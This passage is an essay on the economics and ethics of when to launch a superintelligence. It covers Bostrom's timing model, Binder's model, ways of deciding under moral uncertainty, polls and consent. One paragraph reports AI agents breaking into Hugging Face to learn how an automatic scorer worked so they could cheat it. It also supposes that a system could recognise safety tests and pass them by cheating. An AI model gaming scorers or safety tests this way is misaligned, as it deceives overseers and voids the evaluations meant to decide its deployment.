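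Governments may well fall behind in this way. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the world gives up far more than this to reduce the risk, since the figure leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters. But they also cite a 2024 paper in which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that even governments that care mainly about people now alive should spend far more.

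Rivalry is another reason to doubt that wealth will bring safety. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly warn that the risk may never start to fall if people fail to coordinate. According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad criticised the earlier model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new version answers this criticism, since technology now raises the risk directly. The rivalry objection still applies, because the planner in their model acts for everyone.

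The case for speed is also weaker for step risks, where each new invention is a gamble that people take once. Reaching the invention sooner does not make the gamble safer. The economist Charles Jones models AI risk this way. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous, perhaps because inspectors cannot keep up, acceleration increases the total risk unless people take more precautions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a good policy response could still make a brief acceleration safer. In their model, once safety spending has begun, faster progress prompts people to spend more, and the extra spending protects against every experiment under way. Sewage testing can work like this because one system can detect viruses from many laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that other plausible models would probably produce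 less favourable results.

They also deny that their result is an argument against regulation. In their model, much of the benefit of growth comes from people choosing strict regulation of dangerous technology sooner.

The result gives little support to a race to build advanced AI, because it concerns faster progress across all technologies together. A race would speed up AI but not the defences against it. The main danger is also a step risk, and competition gives companies a reason to neglect the precautions that the model's planner would take. Faster work on vaccines or clean energy fits the model's assumptions better, because it can make people richer and safer without hastening the arrival of advanced AI.

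## Weighing the risk against delay for people now alive

Racing to build advanced AI might not make humanity safer, but it could still benefit people now alive who would die before a slower project finished. Bostrom raised this problem in 2002, when he suggested that even a smooth transition eighty years away could count as "a major existential risk" if a desirable future has to include the people now alive.

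Bostrom (2026) starts from the same standpoint in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people should launch a superintelligence if the only aim is to benefit those already alive. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew attention to the paper in February 2026 (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but wanted to know what follows from it because it might be one part of a more plausible view.

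### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence at once and never launching one. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

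If the chance of dying each year stays at m, remaining life expectancy is 1/m. Let m0 be the death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case, and x the probability that the launch kills everyone. Never launching gives the average person q0/m0 quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better if

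x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life after the launch is longer but no better, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit falls to about 33%. It rises to 67% if each of those 60 years is also twice as good.

The comparison behind the 97% figure leaves out the option of launching later, so the figure is not the risk that people should accept. At a risk of 96%, launching gives an average of 56 years (4% of 1,400), which is more than 40, although almost certainly everyone would die at once. In Bostrom's analogy with risky surgery, a patient with a 96% chance of dying in the operation would want to know whether a better surgeon might be available next year.

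### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research makes the risk p fall at a constant proportional rate k. For each year of waiting, the average person gains the year itself. The risk also falls by kp, which is worth kp/m1 years, because a successful launch is worth 1/m1. Against this, a share m0 of the population dies before the launch, and each of them loses a chance 1 − p of living another 1/m1 years. The gains equal the loss when

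1 + kp/m1 = m0(1 − p)/m1,

which rearranges to

p = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls that far. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105, and the formula gives a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6%. This agrees with the appendix to Bostrom's paper. Launching immediately would give people an average of 700 more years. Waiting raises the average to about 910, even though a fifth of them die before the launch.

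The table applies the formula to other cases. If safety never improves, the limit is 97% again, because waiting brings no benefit and the choice is still between now and never.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
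| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress makes long waits unnecessary, and very slow progress makes them hardly worth the deaths. The longest waits come in between, and only when the launch would be very dangerous to begin with. (Version 1.0 of the paper contains a slip in one such case. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

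### Discounting, quality and risk aversion

The simplest version counts a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about benefits the later they come. In the now-or-never comparison, a remaining life of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years at full value and one of 40 years about 18, so the greatest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait lengthens from 9.4 years to 11.3.

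People might also live better after a successful launch, with less illness and more wealth. If each year were twice as good, the wait would fall to 6.7 years. But even if quality of life improved without limit, people should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%, assuming the same 3% discount rate and 10% annual progress, because a better life after the launch also makes it more important to survive it.

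A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much life improves after the launch. If life does not improve, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5, because the distant years that people hope to gain count for less. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because people are impatient for the better life to begin.

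Bostrom then considers that people may value extra years less the more they already have. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. In his main version, x good years have a value proportional to x^(1−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. He sets γ to 0.26, a typical figure from research on health decisions. Doubling a person's remaining years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, so she would refuse the coin toss. This adjustment raises the best wait in the example from 6.7 years to 8.4.

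| Assumptions, added one after another | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% annual discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Extra years gradually lose value (γ = 0.26) | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The results for this example look stable, but Bostrom tried only values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35. The participants in the health research had normal lifespans, and some people might care far less about their thousandth year than these values of γ imply. Without discounting, a γ of 0.26 lowers the now-or-never limit only from 97% to 93%, while a γ of 0.9 would lower it to 30%.

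### When the prize is wealth

The value of extra wealth usually declines faster than this, so the shape of the curve matters even more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide when to switch off an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones found that the best time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

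A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, there is no growth without it, and it carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. At first, people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. A planner who cares about long-run well-being should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from another 10% of consumption.

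If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner should stop after 40 years, when people are about 55 times as rich, and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The technology and the annual risk are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how much people benefit from becoming very rich.

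Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more total risk if the AI reduces deaths as well as raising incomes. Someone who is already rich may gain little from another doubling of income but a lot from another healthy decade. The case for accepting a high risk from superintelligence therefore depends much more on longer lives than on higher incomes.

### Who would gain from an early launch

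Bostrom's average person has 40 years left, but an old or sick person may have only a few. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, without discounting or any improvement in quality of life. Someone with ten years left does best if the launch comes after about four months. Someone with 60 years left does best if it comes after nearly 13 years, when the risk would be 13%.

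People whose lives are bad also have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, should favour an earlier launch than his main calculations suggest. He also says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the fact that their populations are younger.

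The result depends on who counts as badly off. If people have had a full life by about 70, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date moves considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years at 80 seem less valuable mainly because old people now tend to be ill, lonely or in pain, and he assumes that a superintelligence would restore their health. That is a good answer if rejuvenation works, but the view he rejects would be more plausible if the technology only prolonged old age as it is now.

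Many people also care about other people's chances. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch may want a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

### A pause once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that people could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more detailed version separates the time it takes to build a system from any pause before people use it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, since researchers could then study it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research.

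In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months after the system is ready, then by 25% over the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The risk would fall by almost half in the first 1.3 years and much more slowly afterward.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk falls by 10% a year during the five years it takes to build the system. The risk is about 30% when the system is ready. On Bostrom's main assumptions about discounting, quality and risk aversion, the best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 15%. If the risk today were 20%, the best pause would be less than four months.

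A pause of this kind can be a reason to hurry beforehand, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers in the 50% example could finish the system at once, his calculations favour doing so and then pausing for about four years. The system would launch almost a year earlier than if they had taken five years to finish it and not paused.

This advice could be dangerous if developers follow only the first half. If they finish the system immediately but a rival's progress forces them to launch it without a pause, everyone faces the original 50% risk instead of the 30% that would have remained after five years of slower work. Competition is one of the main reasons developers hurry, and it would also make a long pause hard to keep.

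Tests could help decide how long the pause should be. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails one time in five. People who do not know how dangerous their system is should launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario with five years of building and 10% annual progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk.

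Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His model also assumes that the chance of passing depends only on how dangerous the system is. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn how an automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. A system that could recognise a safety test and cheat on it might pass every time, and people following the rule would take this as a reason to launch early.

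A pause would also do less harm if doctors could slow ageing without a superintelligence, because fewer people would die during the delay. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for better AI safety might then do people no more harm than waiting ten years does now. In this case enhancement and safety support each other, since ordinary research on ageing gives people now alive less reason to take risks with AI.

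Nobody has shown that such a treatment will arrive soon, and Bostrom considers it as a variation, leaving its probability out of his main results. Someone who thinks it has a good chance of arriving in the next 20 years should favour a later launch than those results suggest. But AI systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. In one scenario with an 80% starting risk, doubling the death rate before the launch shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

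### Leaving out future people

The most obvious objection is that the calculation ignores everyone who might live later. It counts the deaths of all eight billion people only as a loss of their remaining years and gives no extra weight to the end of humanity. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could equally stand for the expected share of the population that the launch would kill. A 19% chance that everybody dies is then as bad as the certain death of 19% of people, or about 1.5 billion. Many people would think the first is worse, because nobody would be left to continue what humanity had begun.

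A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very faint chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. That overstates the problem, since the simple rule justifies a gamble only if the chance of success is at least about 3%. But in 1900 it would have justified a gamble with a 5% chance of a 1,400-year life and a 95% chance of extinction. Anyone who is glad that the 20th century did not end that way has a reason to care about people who did not yet exist in 1900.

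Bostrom accepts that the standpoint is incomplete. He replies that governments and voters also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that his earlier papers worked out the implications of concern for all future people. To someone who accepts his argument about the very large future, the few decades that people now alive could lose would matter very little in comparison.

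The difference matters in practice because the people who control AI may care mostly about themselves. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the protection it could give from other threats, and finds that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish actors who want to survive should accept more. Better safety techniques might therefore sometimes increase the danger, if they led such people to launch a system they would otherwise have kept off.

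### Preferences and consent

The calculation also covers only part of what living people want. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the LessWrong discussion that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Haggstrom suggests asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects that almost nobody would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most would think the question was mad.

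A defender could say that people who refuse have misunderstood their own interests. Haggstrom calls this paternalism and finds it especially hard to justify when the supposed benefit comes with a large chance of killing everyone. His point is convincing, but he guesses how people would answer rather than surveying them. People might also think differently about a familiar risk, since many patients accept dangerous surgery when they know they will soon die without it.

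The evidence on how much people care about humanity's future is mixed. Another commenter cited work by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked straightforwardly did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. One of Bostrom's critics pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over many decades. Bostrom replied that they spend much less on these than on present comforts, and often leave large debts to later generations. This suggests that most people care less about the distant future than the philosophers who write about it do, but it doesn't show that they would willingly risk extinction for longer lives.

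Haggstrom's demand for consent raises a separate question, since a company may have no right to make even a good bet for everybody. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. A doctor can explain the chances of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. Bostrom added that the outcome for AI will probably depend on processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate". This defends the analysis, but it gives no reason to think that a favourable result would permit anyone to act on it.

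Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. The bold claim here would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if only existing people mattered. Bostrom does say that his analysis alone doesn't support any policy, but he also states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence, and he ends with a slogan about moving quickly. The criticism of his presentation is fair, but it doesn't affect his calculations.

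### What the numbers assume

Haggstrom points out that some of the calculations favour launching immediately at a 95% risk. This happens in the simplest version if safety research makes no progress. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality, the same case favours never launching. A result that one ordinary assumption can reverse gives very little support to accepting a risk that high.

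Lowering the odds of rejuvenation reduces the now-or-never limit less than one might expect. If a friendly superintelligence had only an even chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and people otherwise still had 40, the limit would fall only from 97% to 94%, because the average gain would still be so large. Even a 5% chance would give a limit of 63%. To justify a low limit, people who doubt that anyone can cure ageing may therefore still have to reject the premise that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good.

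If the gain were modest but certain, waiting would become much more attractive. Suppose a superintelligence would extend remaining life from 40 years to 60 without improving its quality. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 19.5 years, and the risk at launch would be 6.4%.

Bostrom also counts a failed launch as death, with a value of zero. He suggests this may be too pessimistic, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all humans alive. If everybody were sure to survive, a launch would be acceptable on his figures even if misalignment were certain. But a failure could also be worse than death, for example if the system kept people alive under a permanent, cruel tyranny. If that were as bad as a 1,400-year life would be good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%.

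The rate of safety progress may be the most important unknown. If launching now would carry a 50% risk, the best time to launch is today if safety improves by 1% a year, but more than nine years from now if it improves by 10% a year. Nobody has measured this rate. The median AI researcher's estimate of the danger rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which is weak evidence about the danger itself but gives no sign of steady improvement.

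Progress would also depend on how people used the extra time. A launch could be much less dangerous after ten years of careful safety research, but more dangerous after ten years of secret military projects. A calculation that assumes a fixed rate of progress cannot show which kind of delay a particular policy would bring.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern who would keep building AI. Work might move to less careful companies or less cooperative states, and a country that signed an agreement might cheat in secret. If governments exempted national security, development could shift from civilian laboratories to the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons.

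A pause that came too early might seem pointless, and people might then refuse another one when they needed it. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended, before society had a chance to get used to weaker systems. A pause would also expose people for longer to other dangers that a superintelligence might have reduced.

A pause could have political effects that outlast it. Badly designed rules might create paperwork without making anyone safer. The authority that enforced a worldwide ban could become oppressive, and a temporary ban could become permanent if each new group of leaders preferred to wait a little longer. Even an unsuccessful campaign might discredit those who had warned of danger, provoke AI companies into playing down the risks, or drive some supporters to violence.

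Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is. A full comparison would also include the dangers of racing, such as skipping tests and launching a system before anyone can check it properly. Bostrom also mentions that calls for a pause could do good even if they failed, for instance by attracting more money for safety research. The list is most useful for comparing different kinds of pause.

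Bostrom is least worried about a pause by a company that is clearly ahead of its rivals and uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban could stop development from moving abroad, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, and enforcing it might require very strong powers.

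As a middle option, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. When he wrote, it was unclear which company was ahead, and he put any lead at a few months. A company acting alone could therefore manage only the shortest pauses in his calculations, and a pause of a year or more would need its main rivals to agree.

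## Deciding when moral views disagree

If rival companies or governments agreed to pause, they would still have to decide how long to wait, and that depends heavily on whose lives they count. Suppose again that launching a superintelligence today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that the risk falls by 10% a year. With these figures, the person-affecting calculation favours launching after about nine years, while an impersonal one favours waiting about 38 years.

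### One launch, two dates

The longer wait follows from Binder's 2021 timing model. Binder assumes that people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose, and that humanity will achieve its full potential if the superintelligence has the right goals and go extinct if it has the wrong ones. Until they build it, other dangers have a constant probability h of causing extinction each year. The only aim is to maximise the probability of the good outcome. Its timing does not matter, because a few decades are negligible in a future of perhaps a billion years.

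Let p be the risk of launching and k the rate at which it falls. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by kp. It also brings a chance h that something else destroys humanity first, which is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded. The two effects balance when kp = h(1 − p), so people should launch when

p = h/(k + h).

If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105. If h is 0.1% a year, a little more than Ord's estimates imply for all dangers except AI, the launch should wait until its risk has fallen to 0.94%, which takes 37.7 years.

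The person-affecting formula is almost the same, but it uses the rate of ordinary deaths in place of the background extinction risk. In Bostrom's simplified version, about 2.5% of people now alive die each year, 25 times the background extinction risk of 0.1%, so people who count only the living have much more reason to hurry.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | People now alive who die first | Average years left for people now alive | Chance of the good ending |
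|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 50% | None | 700 | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 18.6% | 21% | 910 | 81% |
| 20 years | 6.1% | 39% | 813 | 92% |
| 37.7 years | 0.9% | 61% | 565 | 95% |

Waiting 38 years instead of nine adds about 15 percentage points to humanity's chance of a good future. The longer wait also shortens the lives of people now alive by an average of 345 years, and leaves them worse off than an immediate launch with a 50% chance of killing them.

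The gap between the moral views narrows as the world without superintelligence becomes more dangerous. If the background risk were 1% a year, it would be best on the impersonal view to launch after 16.6 years, at a risk of 8.7%. Someone who expects engineered pandemics to become easy to make therefore has less reason to care which moral view is right.

The 38-year figure also depends on safety improving by 10% a year for nearly four decades. In Bostrom's more detailed scenarios, progress slows to 2% a year. At that rate, launching at a 4.7% risk would be acceptable on the impersonal view, because waiting longer would reduce the risk so little. Binder's model also treats every successful launch as equally good, so it leaves out MacAskill's concern that humanity could survive and still waste most of its potential.

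### Following the likeliest view

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right still has to choose a date. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, compares several ways to decide. The simplest is to follow the theory one finds most probable.

This is easy to apply, but it makes the launch date very unstable. A person who is 51% confident in the person-affecting view would launch after nine years. If a good argument moved her to 49%, she would wait 28 years longer.

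The answer also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she puts 40% on a single person-affecting theory and splits the other 60% equally among three versions of the impersonal view, all of which favour a late launch. Her favourite theory is the person-affecting one, so she launches early, although she is 60% sure that this is a mistake. She can avoid this by choosing the option she thinks is most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. But that rule ignores how much is at stake. Under it, she would launch early if she were 51% sure that a later launch would come slightly too late, even if there were a 49% chance that launching early would recklessly endanger everyone who will ever live.

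### Adding up the stakes

Maximising expected value across moral theories accounts for how much is at stake under each theory. You score each option by each theory, multiply each score by your confidence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers widely accept the same method for ordinary uncertainty about facts.

Adding the two views' scores requires a common unit, and years of human life seem the natural choice. If the wait is 38 years instead of nine, eight billion people lose about 2.8 trillion years of life in total. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, and 15 percentage points of that is a gain of about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 50,000 times the loss.

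A person who gave the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being right would therefore launch just five weeks earlier than someone who was certain of it. With Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² emulated lives, her doubts would make no practical difference. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because a theory can determine the decision merely by implying that the stakes are enormous.

A defender can fairly answer the fanaticism charge by saying that the stakes may really be enormous, and that it would be strange to ignore them because the number is inconvenient. But this reply does not give the competing theories a common unit. A person-affecting theorist thinks that failing to create a person is no loss to anybody, not that an unborn person's year is worth a small fraction of a living person's. Neither theory determines how many uncreated lives on one scale equal a broken obligation to a living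 person on the other. The problem is worse for a theory that absolutely forbids exposing people to lethal danger without their consent, since it may not produce numbers at all.

One remedy is to give each view's scores the same range. If never launching scores 0 on both views and the best date on each view scores 1, a person who finds the views equally likely should launch after a little over 14 years. This removes the effect of the huge populations, but it also discards the claim that one view has more at stake, which was the reason for adding up scores across views. The scores can also depend on which options are listed, so adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can change the best date.

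### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different approach, in which you imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable you find it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom called this a metaphor and did not think it literally correct.

Newberry and Ord specify a voting rule for the moral parliament. Delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Even a small party could win such a lottery, so a majority has a reason to offer it concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk of drawing a fringe option. The delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never discover the deception, as real politicians soon would.

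Suppose each view of the launch has 50 delegates. If they fail to agree, the lottery gives an even chance of launching in nine years or in 38. On average, that gives people now alive 737 years of life and humanity an 88% chance of the good ending. Both parties would do better with any fixed date between about 15 and 25 years from now.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use formal bargaining theory to make the idea precise in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. A standard rule, the Nash solution, picks the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. With the lottery as the fallback, this rule selects a launch after about 19 years, at a risk of 6.5%. The living can then expect 820 years, and humanity has a 92% chance.

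A moral view does not get more delegates because its figures are larger, and multiplying them all by a trillion does not change the Nash solution. Under this solution, someone with 1% confidence in the impersonal view would launch about two months later than someone convinced of the person-affecting view. Under the expected-value method, she would wait almost 38 years.

Delegates can also propose new options. The impersonal party might offer heavy spending on ageing research in return for a later launch. If treatments halved the death rate from the start, the person-affecting party would prefer to launch after 15 years instead of nine.

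Bargaining has costs of its own. If the only options are launching today and never launching, there is nothing to trade, and the parliament cannot tell which side has more to lose. Pairwise votes can also go in circles. Suppose three equal parties rank an early launch, a late launch and no launch at all:

- The first prefers early, then late, then never.
- The second prefers late, then never, then early.
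- The third opposes any launch, but would rather have an early one that helps people now dying than a late one.

The parliament votes for early over late by two parties to one, for late over never, and for never over early. Newberry and Ord concede that this cycle is a major theoretical defect. It would disappear if the parliament settled all of life's decisions at once, but nobody could carry out the calculation. They add that some such defect is almost unavoidable in a method that avoids fanaticism.

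The launch date also depends on how the seats are divided. The Nash solution would give a launch after 13 years if the person-affecting party held 80 of the 100 seats, and after 29 years if it held 20. No experiment or track record can show which division is right. The parliament still seems the most sensible of the three methods, since it gives neither view total control and produces a date that supporters of both can accept. But it does so without comparing how much is at stake under each theory, which someone convinced that a billion years of human life are at risk will not easily accept.

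### Waiting until people know more

Ord proposes postponing choices that depend on disputed moral questions until after the Long Reflection, a collective discussion of which future to aim for. It would begin only once humanity had reached existential security, meaning a low risk of catastrophe that stays low. People are less likely to make a mistake after such a discussion than in a hurry, and a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it has time for it.

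Many people now alive would die before a long period of moral reflection ended. At the present rate, about three billion people would die in 50 years. For this reason, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) treat speed as a separate aim in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They want safe superintelligence to arrive eventually, but also soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of the benefits, and they leave readers to weigh the two aims by their own values.

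The strength of the objection depends on what has to wait. Ord does not propose to stop science or medicine while people reflect. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would not rule out any future, so it could be used at once. Dividing up the galaxies could wait for centuries without hurting anyone. It is harder to say whether radical changes to human minds should wait, because people who had altered their own desires might no longer reach the conclusions they would have reached before.

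If a controlled superintelligence makes humanity safe, the reflection comes after its launch, and people now alive could have longer lives while it continues. If humanity must become safe without a superintelligence, most of them will not get those longer lives. In both cases someone has to stop impatient groups from making irreversible choices early, which brings back the danger of an authority too strong to remove.

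The conflict over wealth should be easier to settle than the conflict over timing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A society that rich could satisfy many different values with small shares of its income. But everyone has to share one launch date, however rich the society is.

### What the public says

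Using an imagined parliament to weigh moral views does not give a person authority to decide for the rest of the world. Opinion polls offer some evidence of what other people want, but the best recent ones cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a launch would put at risk.

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). According to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026), the interviews took place on 24–28 September 2026, when OpenAI's pause was in the news. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

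Few people want to stop AI development altogether. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, respondents preferred slowing it to stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) attributes this partly to competition with China and partly to hopes of medical and scientific breakthroughs. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between approaches, varying the wording to see whether the answers held. Most favoured measures for safe deployment over a ban or leaving companies unrestricted.

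In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on this subject, and the wording favors its position. Developers may never be able to prove that such AI is safe, yet "until it is proven safe" sounds like a short delay with no downside. Still, responses to the AP-NORC question, which has no such slant, lean in the same direction.

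In Bostrom's analysis, old people gain most from an early launch. Pointer reports that 60% of Americans aged 60 and over think AI is moving too fast, compared with 70% of those under 30. The difference is in the direction he would predict, but most older people still think AI is moving too fast, and young people may just be more worried about jobs.

There is less evidence about people's views on radical life extension. In 2013, Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no, though 68% thought that most other people would want them. Respondents may have pictured extra decades of frailty. The survey is also old, and 120 years is far short of 1,400. It does not support the idea that most people would risk their lives for a chance at a very long one.

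The main results of these polls don't measure how people weigh the central trade-off. Someone who says AI is moving too fast could consistently want a launch in nine years or in 38. Pollsters would learn more if they told people how many are likely to die during a ten-year delay and how much the delay might lower the risk, and then asked whether they prefer to wait.

### Consent to a shared gamble

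Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her full share of the risk from a superintelligence built elsewhere. They argue that she is entitled, in fairness, to a matching share of the benefits. More generally, they propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could pay them after the harm occurred. They warn against applying the principle so strictly that it stops useful experiments.

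Compensating someone for a risk improves the gamble for them, but it does not mean they agreed to take it. If a stranger bet your house at good odds and promised you half the winnings, you could still object that he had not asked for your permission.

Governments expose people to some risks without asking each of them, for example by licensing aircraft and power stations. People tolerate this because the risks are small, the benefits are widely shared, and voters can change the rules if things go badly. A launch at 19% risk falls far short of the first condition. Even the impersonal view's 0.9% risk means about 75 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If a launch killed everyone, it would also fail the last condition, because no voters would remain to change the rules.

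Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, as Haggstrom says, but a simple majority would be too weak, since even a 60% vote in favour would expose more than three billion people to the risk against their will. A high threshold, close to the solid majority he suggests, seems the most defensible. It favours waiting, and some people who might have lived would die as a result. But a sick person's need does not usually entitle a doctor to endanger healthy bystanders, so those who want to launch should have to persuade more people than those who want to wait. Waiting also allows those still alive to vote again later.

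A vote would not satisfy everybody. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2021) discusses the liberal principle that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. Under this principle, a government could not defend a nine-year wait by saying that future people do not count, or a 38-year wait by citing 10¹⁸ years of life for people not yet born, because reasonable people reject both premises. It would need reasons that both sides share, such as avoiding a catastrophe that would kill the living and prevent future people from being born. Those reasons rule out a launch today at 50% risk, but they do not settle whether to wait 15 years or 25. For that choice, a fair procedure may be all that a government can offer the losing side.

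A private company has a weaker claim to decide than any government, because nobody elected it and it profits if the gamble succeeds. The US government has no mandate from the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither main party to handle AI. An agreement among the leading AI powers would cover more of the people at risk, but the girl in Azerbaijan would still depend on governments she cannot vote for.
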